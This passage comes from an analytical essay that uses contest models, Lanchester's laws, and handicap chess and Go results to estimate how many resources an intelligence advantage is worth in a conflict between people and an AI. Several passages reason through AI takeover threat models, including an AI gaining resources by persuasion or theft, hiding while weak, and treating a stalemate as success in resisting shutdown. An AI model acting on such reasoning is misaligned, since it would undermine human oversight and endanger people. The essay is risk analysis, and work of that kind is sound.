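Together, these assumptions imply that each contestant's chance of winning is their strength divided by the total strength of all contestants, where strength is some increasing function of effort. The result is the ratio form if multiplying everyone's effort by the same number also leaves the chances unchanged, and the difference form if adding the same amount to everyone's effort does.

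Yu notes that the proofs require at least three contestants. With only two, the last two axioms place no limits on the formula, so Skaperdas's result does not establish which formula to use for one AI against a united humanity. With more contestants, alliances can violate the last axiom, because an outsider's strength affects a contest that the outsider may join.

### Intelligence as a multiplier

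The axiom that equal effort gives equal chances is unsuitable for studying intelligence. Rai and Sarin explain that it amounts to assuming that all contestants are equally good at turning resources into effective effort. They think this assumption is more suitable for contests judged by an organiser than for wars or elections. Hirshleifer mentions the natural remedy of multiplying each side's resources by a measure of its effectiveness.

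Let a be the number of units of its opponents' resources that one unit of the AI's resources can match. The AI's chance is then

p = (aR₁)^m / ((aR₁)^m + R₂^m)

*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) defines an AI's capability in a similar way, as the output it gets towards its goals from each unit of resources, but uses the definition to study bargaining rather than a contest.

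Suppose an AI has one thousandth of its opponents' resources.

| Multiplier a | m = 0.5 | m = 1 | m = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 0.1% | one in a billion |
| 100 | 24% | 9% | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 10,000 | 76% | 91% | 99.9% |

The AI has an even chance of winning when a = 1,000, whatever m is, because the two sides' effective resources are then equal. The same is true in the difference form. But the multiplier that gives the AI a 99 per cent chance is about 4,600 if m is 3, 99,000 if m is 1, and 9.8 million if m is 0.5. Whether intelligence can offset a disadvantage is therefore a separate question from whether it can make victory nearly certain. Evidence that an AI could make up for having few resources does not show that it would probably win, and its victory can be uncertain even when it is more likely than not.

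Luck helps the weaker side. With a = 100, the AI has a 24 per cent chance of winning in the flattest contest, where luck matters most, and only 0.1 per cent in the steepest. A more chaotic world would therefore make a weak AI more dangerous, even though it would also make a strong AI less certain of victory. This weakens the common reassurance that the world is too chaotic for intelligence to decide who wins.

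In a steep contest, intelligence can also look useless until shortly before it becomes decisive. With m = 3, doubling the multiplier from 1 to 2 raises the AI's chance of winning from one in a billion to eight in a billion, while doubling it from 500 to 1,000 raises the chance from 11 to 50 per cent.

These results depend on applying the multiplier to resources before raising them to the power m. Jia and colleagues describe a version that applies a weight afterwards instead. In that version, the weight needed for even odds is 32 if m is 0.5, 1,000 if m is 1, and a billion if m is 3. Both versions can describe the same contests, but calling an AI "100 times stronger" means something different in each.

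### A race to superintelligence

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, use a difference form to ask when two rival states would stop developing superintelligence out of self-interest. If both follow the same policy, the leading state's chance of winning the race is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/σ))

Δ is one side's lead in capability, and σ is what the paper calls technological uncertainty. The steepness is 1/σ, so with more uncertainty the same lead raises the chance of winning by less. A lead of 0.2 gives the leader an 88 per cent chance of winning when σ is 0.1, but 73 per cent when σ is 0.2.

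Each state chooses whether to race or pause. Racing against a state that pauses gives a state an extra 0.15 in capability, but if a racing state wins, it has a 15 per cent chance of losing control of its AI, which is a catastrophe for both states. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss is worth 1 − W, so W is the winner's advantage. C is the harm from a catastrophe, measured relative to the value of a safe win.

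The paper's formulas give the following results for two equally capable states when W is 1, so that a safe loss is worth nothing.

| | σ = 0.1 | σ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of winning by racing while the rival pauses | 82% | 68% |
| Lowest C at which a state pauses if its rival pauses | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Lowest C at which a state pauses even if its rival races | 8.9 | 2.2 |

Doubling the uncertainty, σ, from 0.1 to 0.2 makes racing less tempting, because cutting corners on safety then adds less to the chance of winning. When σ is 0.1, a state will join a mutual pause only if it thinks a catastrophe would be at least 1.6 times as bad as a safe win would be good. When σ is 0.2, the threshold is half that. Reducing W from 1 to 0.7 with σ still at 0.1 lowers the threshold by nearly the same amount, so making defeat less bad could do about as much to encourage a pause as doubling the uncertainty.

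σ is better read as the amount of luck in the race than as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible at all, which is how Roussel and colleagues interpret it. Doubt about whether anyone can succeed should lower both states' chances, but in the formula these always add up to 100 per cent, and a very large σ moves each towards 50 per cent. The model also takes the winner's advantage as given, so it cannot be used to judge whether the first superintelligence would bring decisive power. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge other simplifications, including that each state decides only once and that the race ends when one state succeeds.

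### Where the formulas come from

One objection is that economists chose these formulas for convenience rather than deriving them from observed conflicts. Hwang (2009), in *Three Essays on Conflict and Cooperation*, reports no consensus on whether the ratio or the difference form is better. Changing the form can drastically change a model's conclusions, including those about peace in Hirshleifer's examples. Hwang proposes a more general formula that includes both forms as limiting cases, and fits the rival formulas to data from battles in seventeenth-century Europe and the Second World War.

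The best reply is that the same formulas can be derived from simple models of contests. Suppose each side's performance is its resources multiplied by a random factor, and the better performance wins. Jia and colleagues show that a particular distribution of the random factor gives the ratio form, with a higher m when luck plays a smaller part.

In Baye and Hoppe's model of innovation, m is exactly 1. Rival firms run experiments, each experiment produces an idea of random quality, and the firm with the best idea gets the patent. If one firm runs 200 experiments and its rival runs 100, each of the 300 ideas is equally likely to be the best, so the first firm wins two times in three. An AI that could run 100 experiments for what its rivals spend on one would have a = 100. *Technologies of Conflict* (Jia and Skaperdas, 2011) gives a similar interpretation of the ratio form for war, in which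 each side makes several attempts and only its best one counts.

The odds of winning can rise more steeply with resources in a long war than in each of its battles. *Clausewitz on Auctions* (Häfner 2012) models a war as a tug-of-war made up of many battles and derives the ratio form for the war as a whole. In a simpler version, a side with twice its opponent's effective resources wins each battle with odds of 2 to 1, and the war ends when either side has won three more battles than the other. The stronger side's odds of winning the war are then 2³, or 8 to 1, the same as in a single battle with m = 3. Its advantage grows over repeated battles for the same reason that Ada's small advantage grew over many bets.

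These derivations make the formulas reasonable but do not show that any real war follows them. Jia and colleagues say that most of the influential derivations rest on very restrictive assumptions.

### Why steepness is hard to estimate

To estimate m, researchers need to know how much effort each side made, which they can rarely observe. They use substitutes such as troop numbers, casualties or spending, which leave out morale, logistics and military intelligence. These omissions can make the estimate of m too low. Suppose the true m is 3 and one side has twice the troops, but differences in skill make its troops either four times as effective as the enemy's or a quarter as effective, with equal probability. That side wins 99.8 per cent of the time in the first case and 11 per cent in the second, or about 55 per cent overall. A researcher who counted only troops would estimate m at about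 0.3.

Something like this may explain a result in *Prediction, Proxies, and Power* (Carroll and Kenkel, 2019). Carroll and Kenkel found that the capability ratio, the standard measure of relative military power, predicted the outcomes of military disputes barely better than random guessing. They then used machine learning to build a new measure from the same data, and it predicted outcomes about ten times better. The standard measure's poor predictions are therefore only weak evidence that strength doesn't matter, since much of the problem was how it combined the data.

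Effort also responds to the score, which makes cause and effect hard to separate. In basketball, coaches often rest their best players once a game is effectively over. When Jia estimated contest functions from U.S. professional basketball, he left out games in which one team led by 20 points or more after three quarters, as well as games late in the regular season, when some teams had little left to gain by winning. Researchers who study wars have far fewer cases to choose from. According to Jia and Skaperdas, the only large data set on individual battles across history covers engagements that usually lasted a day at most.

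If every member of one group beats every member of another, the results put a lower limit on the gap between the groups but no upper limit, because a larger gap always fits the results at least as well. The AI Security Institute's network test has this weakness, since GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs.

Win rates between sides with equal resources cannot separate a from m either, because the odds in such a contest are a^m. A lead of 1,200 Elo points means odds of 1,000 to 1, which could come from a multiplier of a = 1,000 with m = 1, or from a = 10 with m = 3. To tell these apart, we have to vary the resources, for example by giving one player a handicap.

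Different formulas can fit the same data about equally well. Jia and colleagues describe two comparisons of the logistic curve with a curve based on the normal distribution. One in 1965 favoured the normal curve on several data sets, and another in 1966 favoured the logistic. A later study of a baseball season found little difference between the two curves.

The two curves give similar chances near even odds but very different ones for extreme underdogs. If an AI has one thousandth of its opponents' resources and no multiplier, the ratio form with m = 1 gives it about one chance in 1,000 of winning. A normal curve that also uses the logarithm of resources and has the same slope at even odds gives it about one in 130,000. We therefore can't use evidence from close contests to calculate the chance of an upset in a very unequal one. The multiplier needed for even odds is more reliable, since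 it is 1,000 under both curves.

### Contests on several fronts

Real conflicts also have several fronts, and each side must decide how to divide its resources among them. The mathematician Émile Borel first analysed this problem, known as the Colonel Blotto game, in 1921. *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma* (Paarporn and Marden, 2026) surveys later research on it. In the basic game, two players divide their budgets among the fronts at the same time, and whoever commits more to a front wins it.

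A predictable player does badly. If a defender with 100 units puts 10 on each of ten equally valuable fronts, an attacker with only 51 units who foresees this can win five of them by putting just over 10 on each. The defender should therefore choose its allocation at random. In a version of the game where players only have to stay within budget on average, a weaker side with resources X wins X/(2Y) of the total value against a stronger side with resources Y, if both play well. The attacker with 51 units would then win about a quarter. The basic game gives nearly the same result when there are ten or more fronts.

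This result separates two ways intelligence could help. An AI might predict its opponents better, or it might get more from each unit of resources. Good randomisation protects a player against any strategy, however clever. If people had 1,000 times the AI's resources and the AI's units were no more effective than theirs, they could guarantee themselves 99.95 per cent of the total value. Randomising does not protect them against a multiplier, though, and their guaranteed share falls to 95 per cent if the multiplier a is 100 and to half if it is 1,000. The guarantee also assumes that people know all the fronts, and a more intelligent opponent might open one they had never thought of.

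The multiplier needed for even odds changes if one side has to win everywhere. A company defending its network must protect every weak point, because an attacker needs to get through only one. Paarporn and Marden show that a defender with n weak points does as well as it would with one weak point against an attacker with n times the budget. If the network has 1,000 weak points, an AI with one thousandth of the company's resources has an even chance of breaking in without any multiplier.

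The roles could be reversed in a struggle for world domination. An AI might need to win on all ten fronts, including several countries' armed forces and power grids, while people could stop it by holding any one of them. If it had one thousandth of their resources, it would need a multiplier of 10,000 for even odds. A multiplier is still useful for describing such conflicts, but the size needed depends heavily on which side can lose a front and still win.

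### Contests that nobody wins

The basic formulas assume that somebody wins, yet many wars end in stalemate. Jia and colleagues describe several ways to allow for draws. In one, a side wins only if its performance exceeds its rival's by a sufficient margin. With two sides and the strengths of the ratio form, this gives

p = C₁^m / (C₁^m + c × C₂^m)

where c is greater than 1 and a larger c makes draws more common. If c is 3, two equal sides each win a quarter of the time and draw half the time. With m = 1, a side with a tenfold lead wins 77 per cent of the time instead of 91, and most of the difference consists of draws.

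Draws matter for decisive power because a stalemate would leave the AI without control of the world. If m = 1 and c = 3, an AI with one thousandth of its opponents' resources needs a multiplier of 3,000 to have an even chance of outright victory, compared with 1,000 if draws were impossible. With m = 3, it needs about 1,440, so the threshold now depends on steepness too. But an AI that only wanted to stop people from shutting it down could treat a stalemate as a success. With m = 1 and c = 3, a multiplier of about 333 would give it an even chance of at least a draw.

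## How many resources an intelligence advantage is worth

If a chess engine beats a player in every game, the results show only that the engine is much stronger. To find out how much stronger, we can take away the engine's pieces until the player starts to win. The exchange rate is the handicap at which the more intelligent side wins half the time, or takes half the points in a game that allows draws. Let W be the chance that side A, with intelligence x and resources R, beats side B, with intelligence y and resources S. The exchange rate is the ratio S/R at which

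W(x, R; y, S) = ½

In the simplest contest formulas this ratio is the multiplier a, whatever the steepness.

The exchange rate between intelligence and resources needs no unit of intelligence. x and y only identify the two sides, and scoring them on a different scale would not change which pieces the engine has to give up. We do need a unit for the resource, and a rate in one unit does not convert into another. For example, if a chess engine can spare a rook against a grandmaster, we can't infer how many soldiers it could spare against a general.

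### Lanchester's laws

In his book *Aircraft in Warfare* (1916), the British engineer Frederick Lanchester worked out exchange rates between numbers and effectiveness for two kinds of battle. In the first kind, such as hand-to-hand fighting or a battle in a narrow pass, only equal numbers can fight at once. If each soldier on the smaller side defeats α opponents on average before falling, N soldiers can defeat αN opponents. The side's strength is therefore αN, a result known as the linear law. Under this law, a side outnumbered 2 to 1 can match its opponent if its soldiers are twice as effective.

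Guns change this, because everyone in a large force can fire at the same small one. When 1,000 soldiers face 2,000 equally good ones, twice as many guns fire at half as many targets. The smaller side loses a given share of its soldiers four times as fast, so its soldiers must be four times as effective to keep pace. If N soldiers of effectiveness α fight M soldiers of effectiveness β, their losses follow

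dN/dt = −βM and dM/dt = −αN

and αN² − βM² stays the same throughout the battle. The side with the greater strength, αN² or βM², wins. This is the square law.

| Outnumbered by | Effectiveness needed, linear law | Effectiveness needed, square law |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 10 to 1 | 10 | 100 |
| 1,000 to 1 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |

Under Lanchester's square law, making each weapon a hundred times as effective lets a force match an enemy only ten times its size. An AI would therefore get a poor return from better aim or faster reactions in an open battle.

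A clever commander can also choose who fights whom. Lanchester applied the square law to Nelson's plan for Trafalgar, which assumed that 40 British ships would meet 46 French and Spanish ones. In a straight fight between equally good ships, the British would lose, because their strength would be 40², or 1,600, against 46², or 2,116. Nelson planned to cut the enemy line in half and attack 23 ships with 32 of his own, while his other eight delayed the rest. This makes the British total 32² + 8² = 1,088, against 23² + 23² = 1,058, and the British win with five or six ships left. In the actual battle, 27 British ships fought 33 and lost none, so better gunnery must have helped too.

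Under the square law, an army facing an enemy n times its size needs soldiers n² times as effective as the enemy's to break even. If it can fight the enemy in k equal parts, one after another, they need to be only n²/k times as effective. An army that split a force twice its size into four parts would break even with soldiers no better than the enemy's. Under the linear law, splitting the enemy gains nothing. Good generalship is therefore worth most in battles where numbers also matter most, provided that the enemy fails to prevent the split.

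### Estimates from real battles

J. H. Engel tested the square law in 1954 on the battle of Iwo Jima, where about 73,000 Americans landed against 21,500 Japanese defenders. The law matched daily American troop numbers closely if each defender was about five times as effective as each attacker. Under the law, defenders outnumbered 3.4 to 1 needed to be about 11.5 times as effective to fight evenly, and they lost. Their advantage came largely from tunnels and bunkers, not from greater intelligence. Engel had no daily figures for Japanese strength, so he could check only the model's predictions for American troops.

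Trevor Dupuy, the retired US Army colonel whose study Hirshleifer used, tried to isolate the effect of troop quality. His model scored each side's numbers and weapons, adjusted the scores for factors such as terrain, weather and defensive positions, and predicted a result. He compared the predictions with the actual results of several dozen engagements in Italy and north-western Europe, and attributed the difference to what he called combat effectiveness. He estimated that 100 German soldiers were worth roughly 120 British or American ones.

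This number is whatever the rest of the model doesn't explain, so it includes any errors in the other scores. If Dupuy overrated Allied artillery or aircraft, the Germans would look better than they were. The historian John Sloan Brown objected in 1986 that the sample also over-represented Germany's best divisions, and disputed that ordinary German units were superior.

Even if Dupuy was right, the 20 per cent covers training, experience, leadership and cohesion as well as intelligence, and it compares two human armies, so we can't use it to estimate what a far more intelligent commander could do. A proper measurement would require fighting the same battle many times with different numbers of troops. Nobody can do that with armies, but chess players have for centuries played games in which one side starts with fewer pieces.

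### An amateur against Stockfish

Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, compared humanity fighting a superhuman AI to an amateur playing a chess grandmaster. He thought it pointless to discuss the details of such a fight, because nobody can expect to beat a superior opponent. In 2023, the blogger titotal tested this in *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?* by playing against the chess engine Stockfish with some of its pieces missing.

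The players' Elo ratings were about 1100 and 3549, by titotal's estimate. The Elo formula gives the amateur about one chance in 1.3 million in an ordinary game. Each side normally starts with 39 points of material, counting a queen as nine points, a rook as five, a bishop or knight as three and a pawn as one.

| Pieces missing from Stockfish's side | titotal's lead in material | Result for titotal |
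|---|---|---|
| Queen | 30% | 9 wins in 10 games |
| Two bishops | 18% | 2 wins in 4 games |
| Rook | 15% | 1 win in about 50 games |

With an extra knight, titotal lost every time. For this pair of players, the stronger player's advantage was therefore worth about two bishops. The estimate is rough, since 2 wins in 4 games are consistent with a true win rate from 7 to 93 per cent, but the queen and rook games bound it on both sides.

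The same gap in skill looks enormous when measured as a win probability and small when measured as the extra resources needed to offset it. In chess, odds of more than a million to one against an amateur disappeared once the amateur had 18 per cent more material. The chance of winning rises very steeply with material, so a skill advantage equivalent to a little extra material is enough for near-certain victory between equal forces. Someone who knows only that an AI would almost certainly beat people on equal terms therefore knows very little about how many resources people would need to stop it.

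The rook result shows that the kind of resource matters too. A rook is nominally worth only one point less than two bishops, but titotal won about half the games with a two-bishop advantage and only 2 per cent with a rook advantage. The rook starts in a corner and is most useful late in the game, so titotal was effectively playing Stockfish on equal terms for the first part of each game. By the time the rook came into play, titotal had usually lost most of the lead. An army that takes months to mobilise can similarly lose much of its advantage before it is ready to fight.

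When titotal won, it was by playing cautiously and trading pieces at every opportunity. A player with an extra queen starts with 39 points of material to the engine's 30, or 30 per cent more. After both sides lose their bishops and knights, the lead is 27 to 18, or 50 per cent more, and the engine has fewer pieces left to set traps with. Equal losses also favour the larger side under Lanchester's square law, because they increase the ratio between the two forces.

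Miles's conclusion follows only when the two sides have equal forces. "All I need is an extra queen," titotal writes. However intelligent the opponent, some imbalance of resources must be too large to overcome.

### Engines trained on human mistakes

Stockfish was a relatively easy opponent for this purpose, because it chooses moves as though the other side will reply almost perfectly. When it is a queen down, it therefore rates every move as losing and has little basis for choosing a trap that a person would probably fall into. titotal noticed this problem in the rook games and suggested that a grandmaster might do better than the engine by steering towards positions that an amateur finds difficult.

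Developers of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine, fixed this weakness. *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (Marcogio9, 2024) describes how they retrained its neural network on games in which it started a knight down against a program that imitated strong human players. The new version then played 18 games against the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman, with 15 minutes each plus ten seconds a move. It won 14, drew 2 and lost 2. Komodo Dragon, an engine without this specialised network, had won 3, drawn 8 and lost 10 of its 21 games against grandmasters at the same handicap. Leela took 83 per cent of the points and Komodo 33 per cent, which corresponds to a difference of about 400 Elo points, although they faced different opponents.

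Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best players of fast chess, did little better than Lenderman. Kaufman (2025), a grandmaster and Leela contributor, reports in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* that Nakamura lost a blitz match to Leela 14 to 2 with an extra knight. With an extra rook, he lost 9.5 to 4.5 at three minutes a game plus two seconds a move, even though he played white in eight of the 14 games. With an extra queen, he drew a match at bullet chess, which is faster than blitz. The step from knight to rook improved his results by only about 200 Elo points, less than he had expected. Leela had a faster graphics card for the rook match, but Kaufman thinks this made only a modest difference.

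The closest comparison to titotal's games is a public challenge from early 2026, described in Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026). Leela started without its queen and its human opponent without a knight, so the human had 36 points of material to Leela's 30. That 20 per cent lead is nearly the same as the one two bishops gave titotal. The organisers offered $300 to the first titled player to achieve a winning score over 30 games.

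At three minutes a game, Leela scored over 86 per cent against strong players in the first 300 games, so the organisers added a second per move. International masters and grandmasters then played more than 400 games at the slower speed. Only Jeffery Xiong, a grandmaster with a blitz rating above 2700, beat Leela overall, by 20 to 14. The next-best player lost 32 to 25, and no one else came close to an even score. Leela ran on one graphics card that could handle up to eight games at once, and it had no network trained for this handicap.

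A material lead of about a fifth was enough for an 1100-rated amateur against Stockfish, but not for most grandmasters against Leela at blitz. The contests differ in speed and the pieces removed, so we can't attribute the whole difference to training. Still, one amateur rated about 2100 on the chess site Lichess beat Stockfish on the first attempt with an extra rook, then needed more than 50 very fast games to beat Leela once with an extra queen.

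Leela got more out of fewer pieces because it had a model of the mistakes people make, and it didn't have to become better at ordinary chess to do so. Kaufman says part of the skill is refusing equal trades, since it is better to be behind by 9 to 8 than by 5 to 4. Leela also aims for closed positions, where a player with a large lead may struggle to break through without giving up some of that lead. The developers tested it against programs trained on human games and found it far better than any normal engine at playing with a handicap.

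These results weaken titotal's evidence but not the logic of the reply to Miles. Strong players who have an extra queen and enough time still beat Leela. However, experts badly misjudged how large a handicap a stronger player could overcome. In the nineteenth century, when handicap chess was popular, players generally regarded a rook as the most that anyone could give an experienced club player. Their guess drew on long experience of a simple game with fixed rules, and we have no comparable experience of fighting machines that are smarter than us.

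Larger samples exist, but they are harder to interpret. Lichess has records of thousands of games by a version of Leela that offers 14 handicaps, from two knights to a queen and both rooks. People choose which handicap to play, one user played more than a thousand of the games in a single rating band, and the records mix Leela's games as White and as Black. The person who compiled the records suspects they overstate Leela's strength, perhaps by a couple of hundred rating points.

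### Skill, time and practice

The exchange rate also depends on how well the weaker side can use its extra resources. titotal quotes Kaufman's estimates of how large a skill gap an extra knight offsets in chess, which are based on long experience of handicap games.

| Stronger player's rating | Weaker player's rating | Value of the knight in Elo points |
|---|---|---|
| 2400 | 1800 | 600 |
| 1800 | 1400 | 400 |
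| 1400 | 1100 | 300 |
| 1100 | 900 | 200 |

An extra knight makes up for a gap of around 1,000 rating points when the weaker player is an international master, but perhaps 50 points between average eight-year-olds. Children constantly lose pieces by accident, which masters rarely do, so an extra piece soon stops mattering in children's games. As a child, titotal regularly lost to a father who played without his queen. A near-beginner who had played about 15 ordinary games of chess needed nine attempts to beat the chess engine Leela when it played without bishops or knights.

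We therefore cannot infer the exchange rate between intelligence and resources from the gap in intelligence alone. Two pairs of players can each have a gap of 600 Elo points and need very different handicaps. In conflicts between people and an AI, the rate depends partly on how competently governments would use their armies, money and control of electricity, because a government that loses resources through blunders needs many more of them.

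Thinking time has an equally large effect. Leela moves quickly at every speed, so a longer game mainly helps the human. Rough estimates from spring 2025 give the international rating a player with an extra queen needed to break even against Leela.

| Time for each player | Rating needed to break even |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 2850 |
| 1 minute plus 1 second a move | 2550 |
| 3 minutes plus 2 seconds a move | 2350 |
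| 10 minutes plus 5 seconds a move | 2150 |

One additional second per move lowered the requirement by about 300 points. Under the Elo formula, an 1100-rated player would still score only about one point in 400 games at the slowest of these speeds. People who had to respond to an attack on their computer networks within minutes would be like the one-minute player, but they would be much better placed in a struggle that lasted years.

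Practice also helps. Xiong had a losing record on his first day against Leela, and told the organisers that his many earlier one-minute games against the queen-odds version had been useful. Leela Chess Zero also reports that players found it fairly easy to draw, because Leela usually accepted a repetition of moves when it was far behind. A human side that only needed to avoid defeat could therefore do so with a smaller lead than the challenge required.

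### Two stones in Go

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board of 361 intersections, and each tries to surround more territory than the other. A weaker player can receive a handicap, which is extra stones on the board at the start. In July 2026 the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo of South Korea, played three games with a two-stone handicap against KataGo, a leading Go engine. Seoul Shinmun's *AI 바둑神 꺾은 ‘인간승리’…신진서, 카타고 상대 극적인 역전승* (2026) reports that he lost the first and won the next two, the last by 11.5 points.

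Time was part of the handicap. According to Yangcheng Evening News' *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), Shin had five hours for each game, while KataGo had 20 seconds a move and could not calculate while he was thinking. Three games are too few to estimate the exchange rate precisely, because a player who wins two out of three might have a true chance of winning each game of anywhere from 9 to 99 per cent.

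The two-stone handicap was still surprisingly small, worth only about 17 points, or 5 per cent of the board. Lee Sedol and Ke Jie, two of the best players of their time, had lost to earlier Go programs without a handicap, Lee by 4 games to 1 in 2016 and Ke by 3 to 0 in 2017. KataGo is much stronger than the program that beat Lee. Go players used to say that a top professional would need three stones to play against God, and the match result is roughly consistent with that estimate.

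Shin won much as titotal did. He opened the second game with a long standard sequence that settled a large area early and left KataGo less room to catch up. Seoul Shinmun also credits him with avoiding fights. Yangcheng Evening News explains that when an engine starts a fight or leaves a weak group undefended, its human opponent is almost sure that the engine has already worked out the consequences. This belief affects the human's nerves as well as their choice of move.

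Hong Kong Economic Journal's *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026) reports that, before the moves of the third game had much effect, computer analysis put Shin 18.5 points ahead with a 99 per cent chance of winning. Such estimates assume that both sides play equally well from then on. KataGo had won the first game from the same handicap, so 99 per cent was plainly too high for a game between KataGo and a person.

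KataGo learned mainly by playing against itself, so, like Stockfish, it chooses moves on the assumption that its opponent is strong. Leela's results suggest that a Go engine trained against imitations of top professionals could give a larger handicap than one trained for even games. Two stones may therefore be a low estimate of the handicap a superhuman Go player could give.

The value of a Go handicap is also not proportional to its number of stones (antti 2020, *Table*). In an even game under Japanese rules, Black moves first and White receives 6.5 points in compensation. In a "one-stone" handicap, Black moves first and White gets no compensation, so the handicap is worth 6.5 points, or half a move. A two-stone handicap is worth one and a half moves, or 19.5 points, which is three times as much.

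Suppose Ann and Bea are evenly matched at Go when Ann gives Bea a one-stone handicap, and Bea and Cat are evenly matched when Bea gives Cat one stone. The two gaps in skill add up to 13 points, but a two-stone handicap is worth 19.5, so if Ann gives Cat two stones, she should expect to lose more often than not.

Counting Go handicaps in points rather than stones removes most of this problem. By KataGo's estimates, each stone after the second adds between 12.5 and 16.5 points, for a total of 122.5 points at nine stones. The estimates for large handicaps are doubtful, because KataGo had little training on them, and a book from 1969 put nine stones at about 140 points. Chess has no similar fix, since the value of a knight changes with the players' skill. We therefore can't calculate how many resources an AI could give to a general staff by measuring its advantage over amateurs and subtracting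 the generals' advantage over the same amateurs.

### How real conflict differs from a board game

Board games may understate what intelligence is worth, because the pieces can't change sides. Suppose people have 1,000 units of resources and an AI has one, so the AI needs an exchange rate of 1,000 to have an even chance. If it first gains control of a tenth of the human total, by trade, persuasion or theft, it has 101 units against 900 and needs a rate of only about nine. Under Lanchester's square law, the effectiveness it needs from each unit falls from a million times that of a human unit to about 80 times.

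titotal accepts that secret information, a wider choice of strategies, new technology and betrayal all favour the more intelligent side in the real world. Inventing a weapon is like adding a new piece to the board after the game has begun. Human generals have also won while vastly outnumbered, so titotal expects that people would need far more than the 30 per cent lead that a queen provides.

On the other hand, the imbalance in resources could be far greater than in any handicap game. An AI that people discovered early might face all the world's armed forces while it still depended on people for electricity and servers. However clever it was, it might be unable to stop a missile aimed at the building that houses it. Its position might be like having only a king and a pawn in chess, and even Leela could not beat competent opponents from that position.

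Games also make intelligence look more valuable than it would be in a real struggle for power. A chess engine is given the exact rules and the full position, and it can calculate what each move leads to. Leela's developers could also have it practise against programs that imitate human players until it had learned which traps work. Nobody can stage the same coup or banking crisis thousands of times. An AI could learn a great deal about people from books and conversations, but it would have less direct evidence about which deceptions succeed, and it would have to guess what its opponents knew.

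How far the weaker side can simplify the conflict may matter more than any of this. Both titotal and Shin won by making the game simpler, while Leela wins by keeping it complicated. People in a conflict with an AI could simplify too, for example by disconnecting power stations from the internet or giving orders on paper. But this would seriously harm their economies and armies, which run on computers, whereas a chess player loses nothing by an even trade of bishops. On this point, real conflict probably favours the more intelligent side.

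A more basic objection, from one reader of titotal's post, is that a lead in resources helps only people who know they are in a fight. The reader argued that detecting deceit is itself a contest of intelligence, and that a superintelligence would not reveal itself while it was weak, so the armies might never be used. This is a good argument against relying on early discovery, but it depends on the AI hiding successfully every time, and small chances of detection add up over many steps, as they did for the intruder on a defended network.

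The two sides may also get different numbers of attempts. Xiong could lose all day, think about his mistakes and play again the next morning. Shin changed his approach after losing the first game. People who survived a failed takeover could study it and prepare for the next one, while the AI responsible might not get to try again. But if the first attempt succeeded, people would have no opportunity to learn from it.

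## When other inputs are scarce

In economics, intelligence is one factor of production among several, and its marginal return depends on how much of the others is available. Dario Amodei applied this idea to AI in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He gives the example of an air force, which needs both planes and pilots, so hiring more pilots does little good once it has run out of planes. He proposes asking which other factors would limit what more intelligence could achieve if intelligence were plentiful.

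"Machines of Loving Grace", by Dario Amodei, lists five factors that can limit what intelligence achieves. The outside world moves at its own speed, so cells take days to grow however clever the biologist is. Data may be missing, as in particle physics, where theorists have many theories and few measurements to choose between them. Some systems are chaotic, so even great intelligence can't predict them far ahead. Laws and people's habits slow the use of new inventions. The laws of physics also set limits, for example on how many transistors fit on a chip.

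Amodei expects intelligence to be "initially heavily bottlenecked by the other factors of production" and then to find ways around most of them. For example, an AI short of data could help build a bigger particle accelerator, or find a way to learn from cells in a dish what now takes experiments on live animals. He thinks major discoveries in biology could come at least ten times as often if there were many more talented researchers. One of his reasons is that biologists knew about the bacterial immune system behind the gene-editing tool CRISPR for about 25 years before anyone thought of using it to edit genes. This suggests that ideas were scarcer than equipment, although laboratory tools also improved during those years.

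Laws and habits limit only an AI that respects them. Amodei says an aligned AI, one that shares human values, would not want to break laws or harm people, and he leaves unaligned AI to discussions of risk. An AI seeking power would have more options than his list allows, but more people would try to stop it.

### Complements and substitutes

Economists often describe how two inputs work together with a constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function:

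Y = (0.5K^ρ + 0.5I^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Y is output, K is physical inputs such as machines and materials, and I is intelligence. The parameter ρ, which is always below 1, sets how easily one input can replace the other. The inputs are complements when ρ is negative, like planes and pilots, and substitutes when ρ is positive, as when a delivery firm saves fuel by planning better routes. Many economists instead quote the elasticity of substitution, 1/(1 − ρ), which is below 1 for complements and above 1 for substitutes.

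With K fixed at 1, output rises as follows. (As ρ approaches zero, the formula becomes the square root of K × I.)

| Intelligence I | Output, ρ = −1 | Output, ρ = 0 | Output, ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.82 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 10 | 30 |
| 1,000 | 1.998 | 32 | 266 |

Marginal returns to intelligence diminish in all three columns, but only the first column has a limit on output, which can never exceed 2. In the last column, the marginal return never falls below a quarter of a unit of output.

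If we know only that two inputs are complements, we know very little about how high the ceiling is. For negative ρ the ceiling is 2^(−1/ρ) times K, which is 2K when ρ is −1, 32K when ρ is −0.2 and 1,024K when ρ is −0.1. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* applies a CES function to AI research with ρ at −0.2, and finds that unlimited superintelligent researchers could speed up progress about 30 times with computing power held fixed. Computing power is a bottleneck there in the economist's sense, but a thirtyfold lead would be enormous in most contests.

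### Intelligence saturation

The neuroscientist Konrad Kording and the labour economist Ioana Marinescu build a larger model on the same function in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work* (2025), a Brookings Institution working paper. They divide the economy into two sectors. The intelligence sector covers all work that people can do remotely. The physical sector covers all work that needs a person or machine on site, including surgery and classroom teaching, however much thought it takes. Each sector has its own capital, and workers move to whichever pays better.

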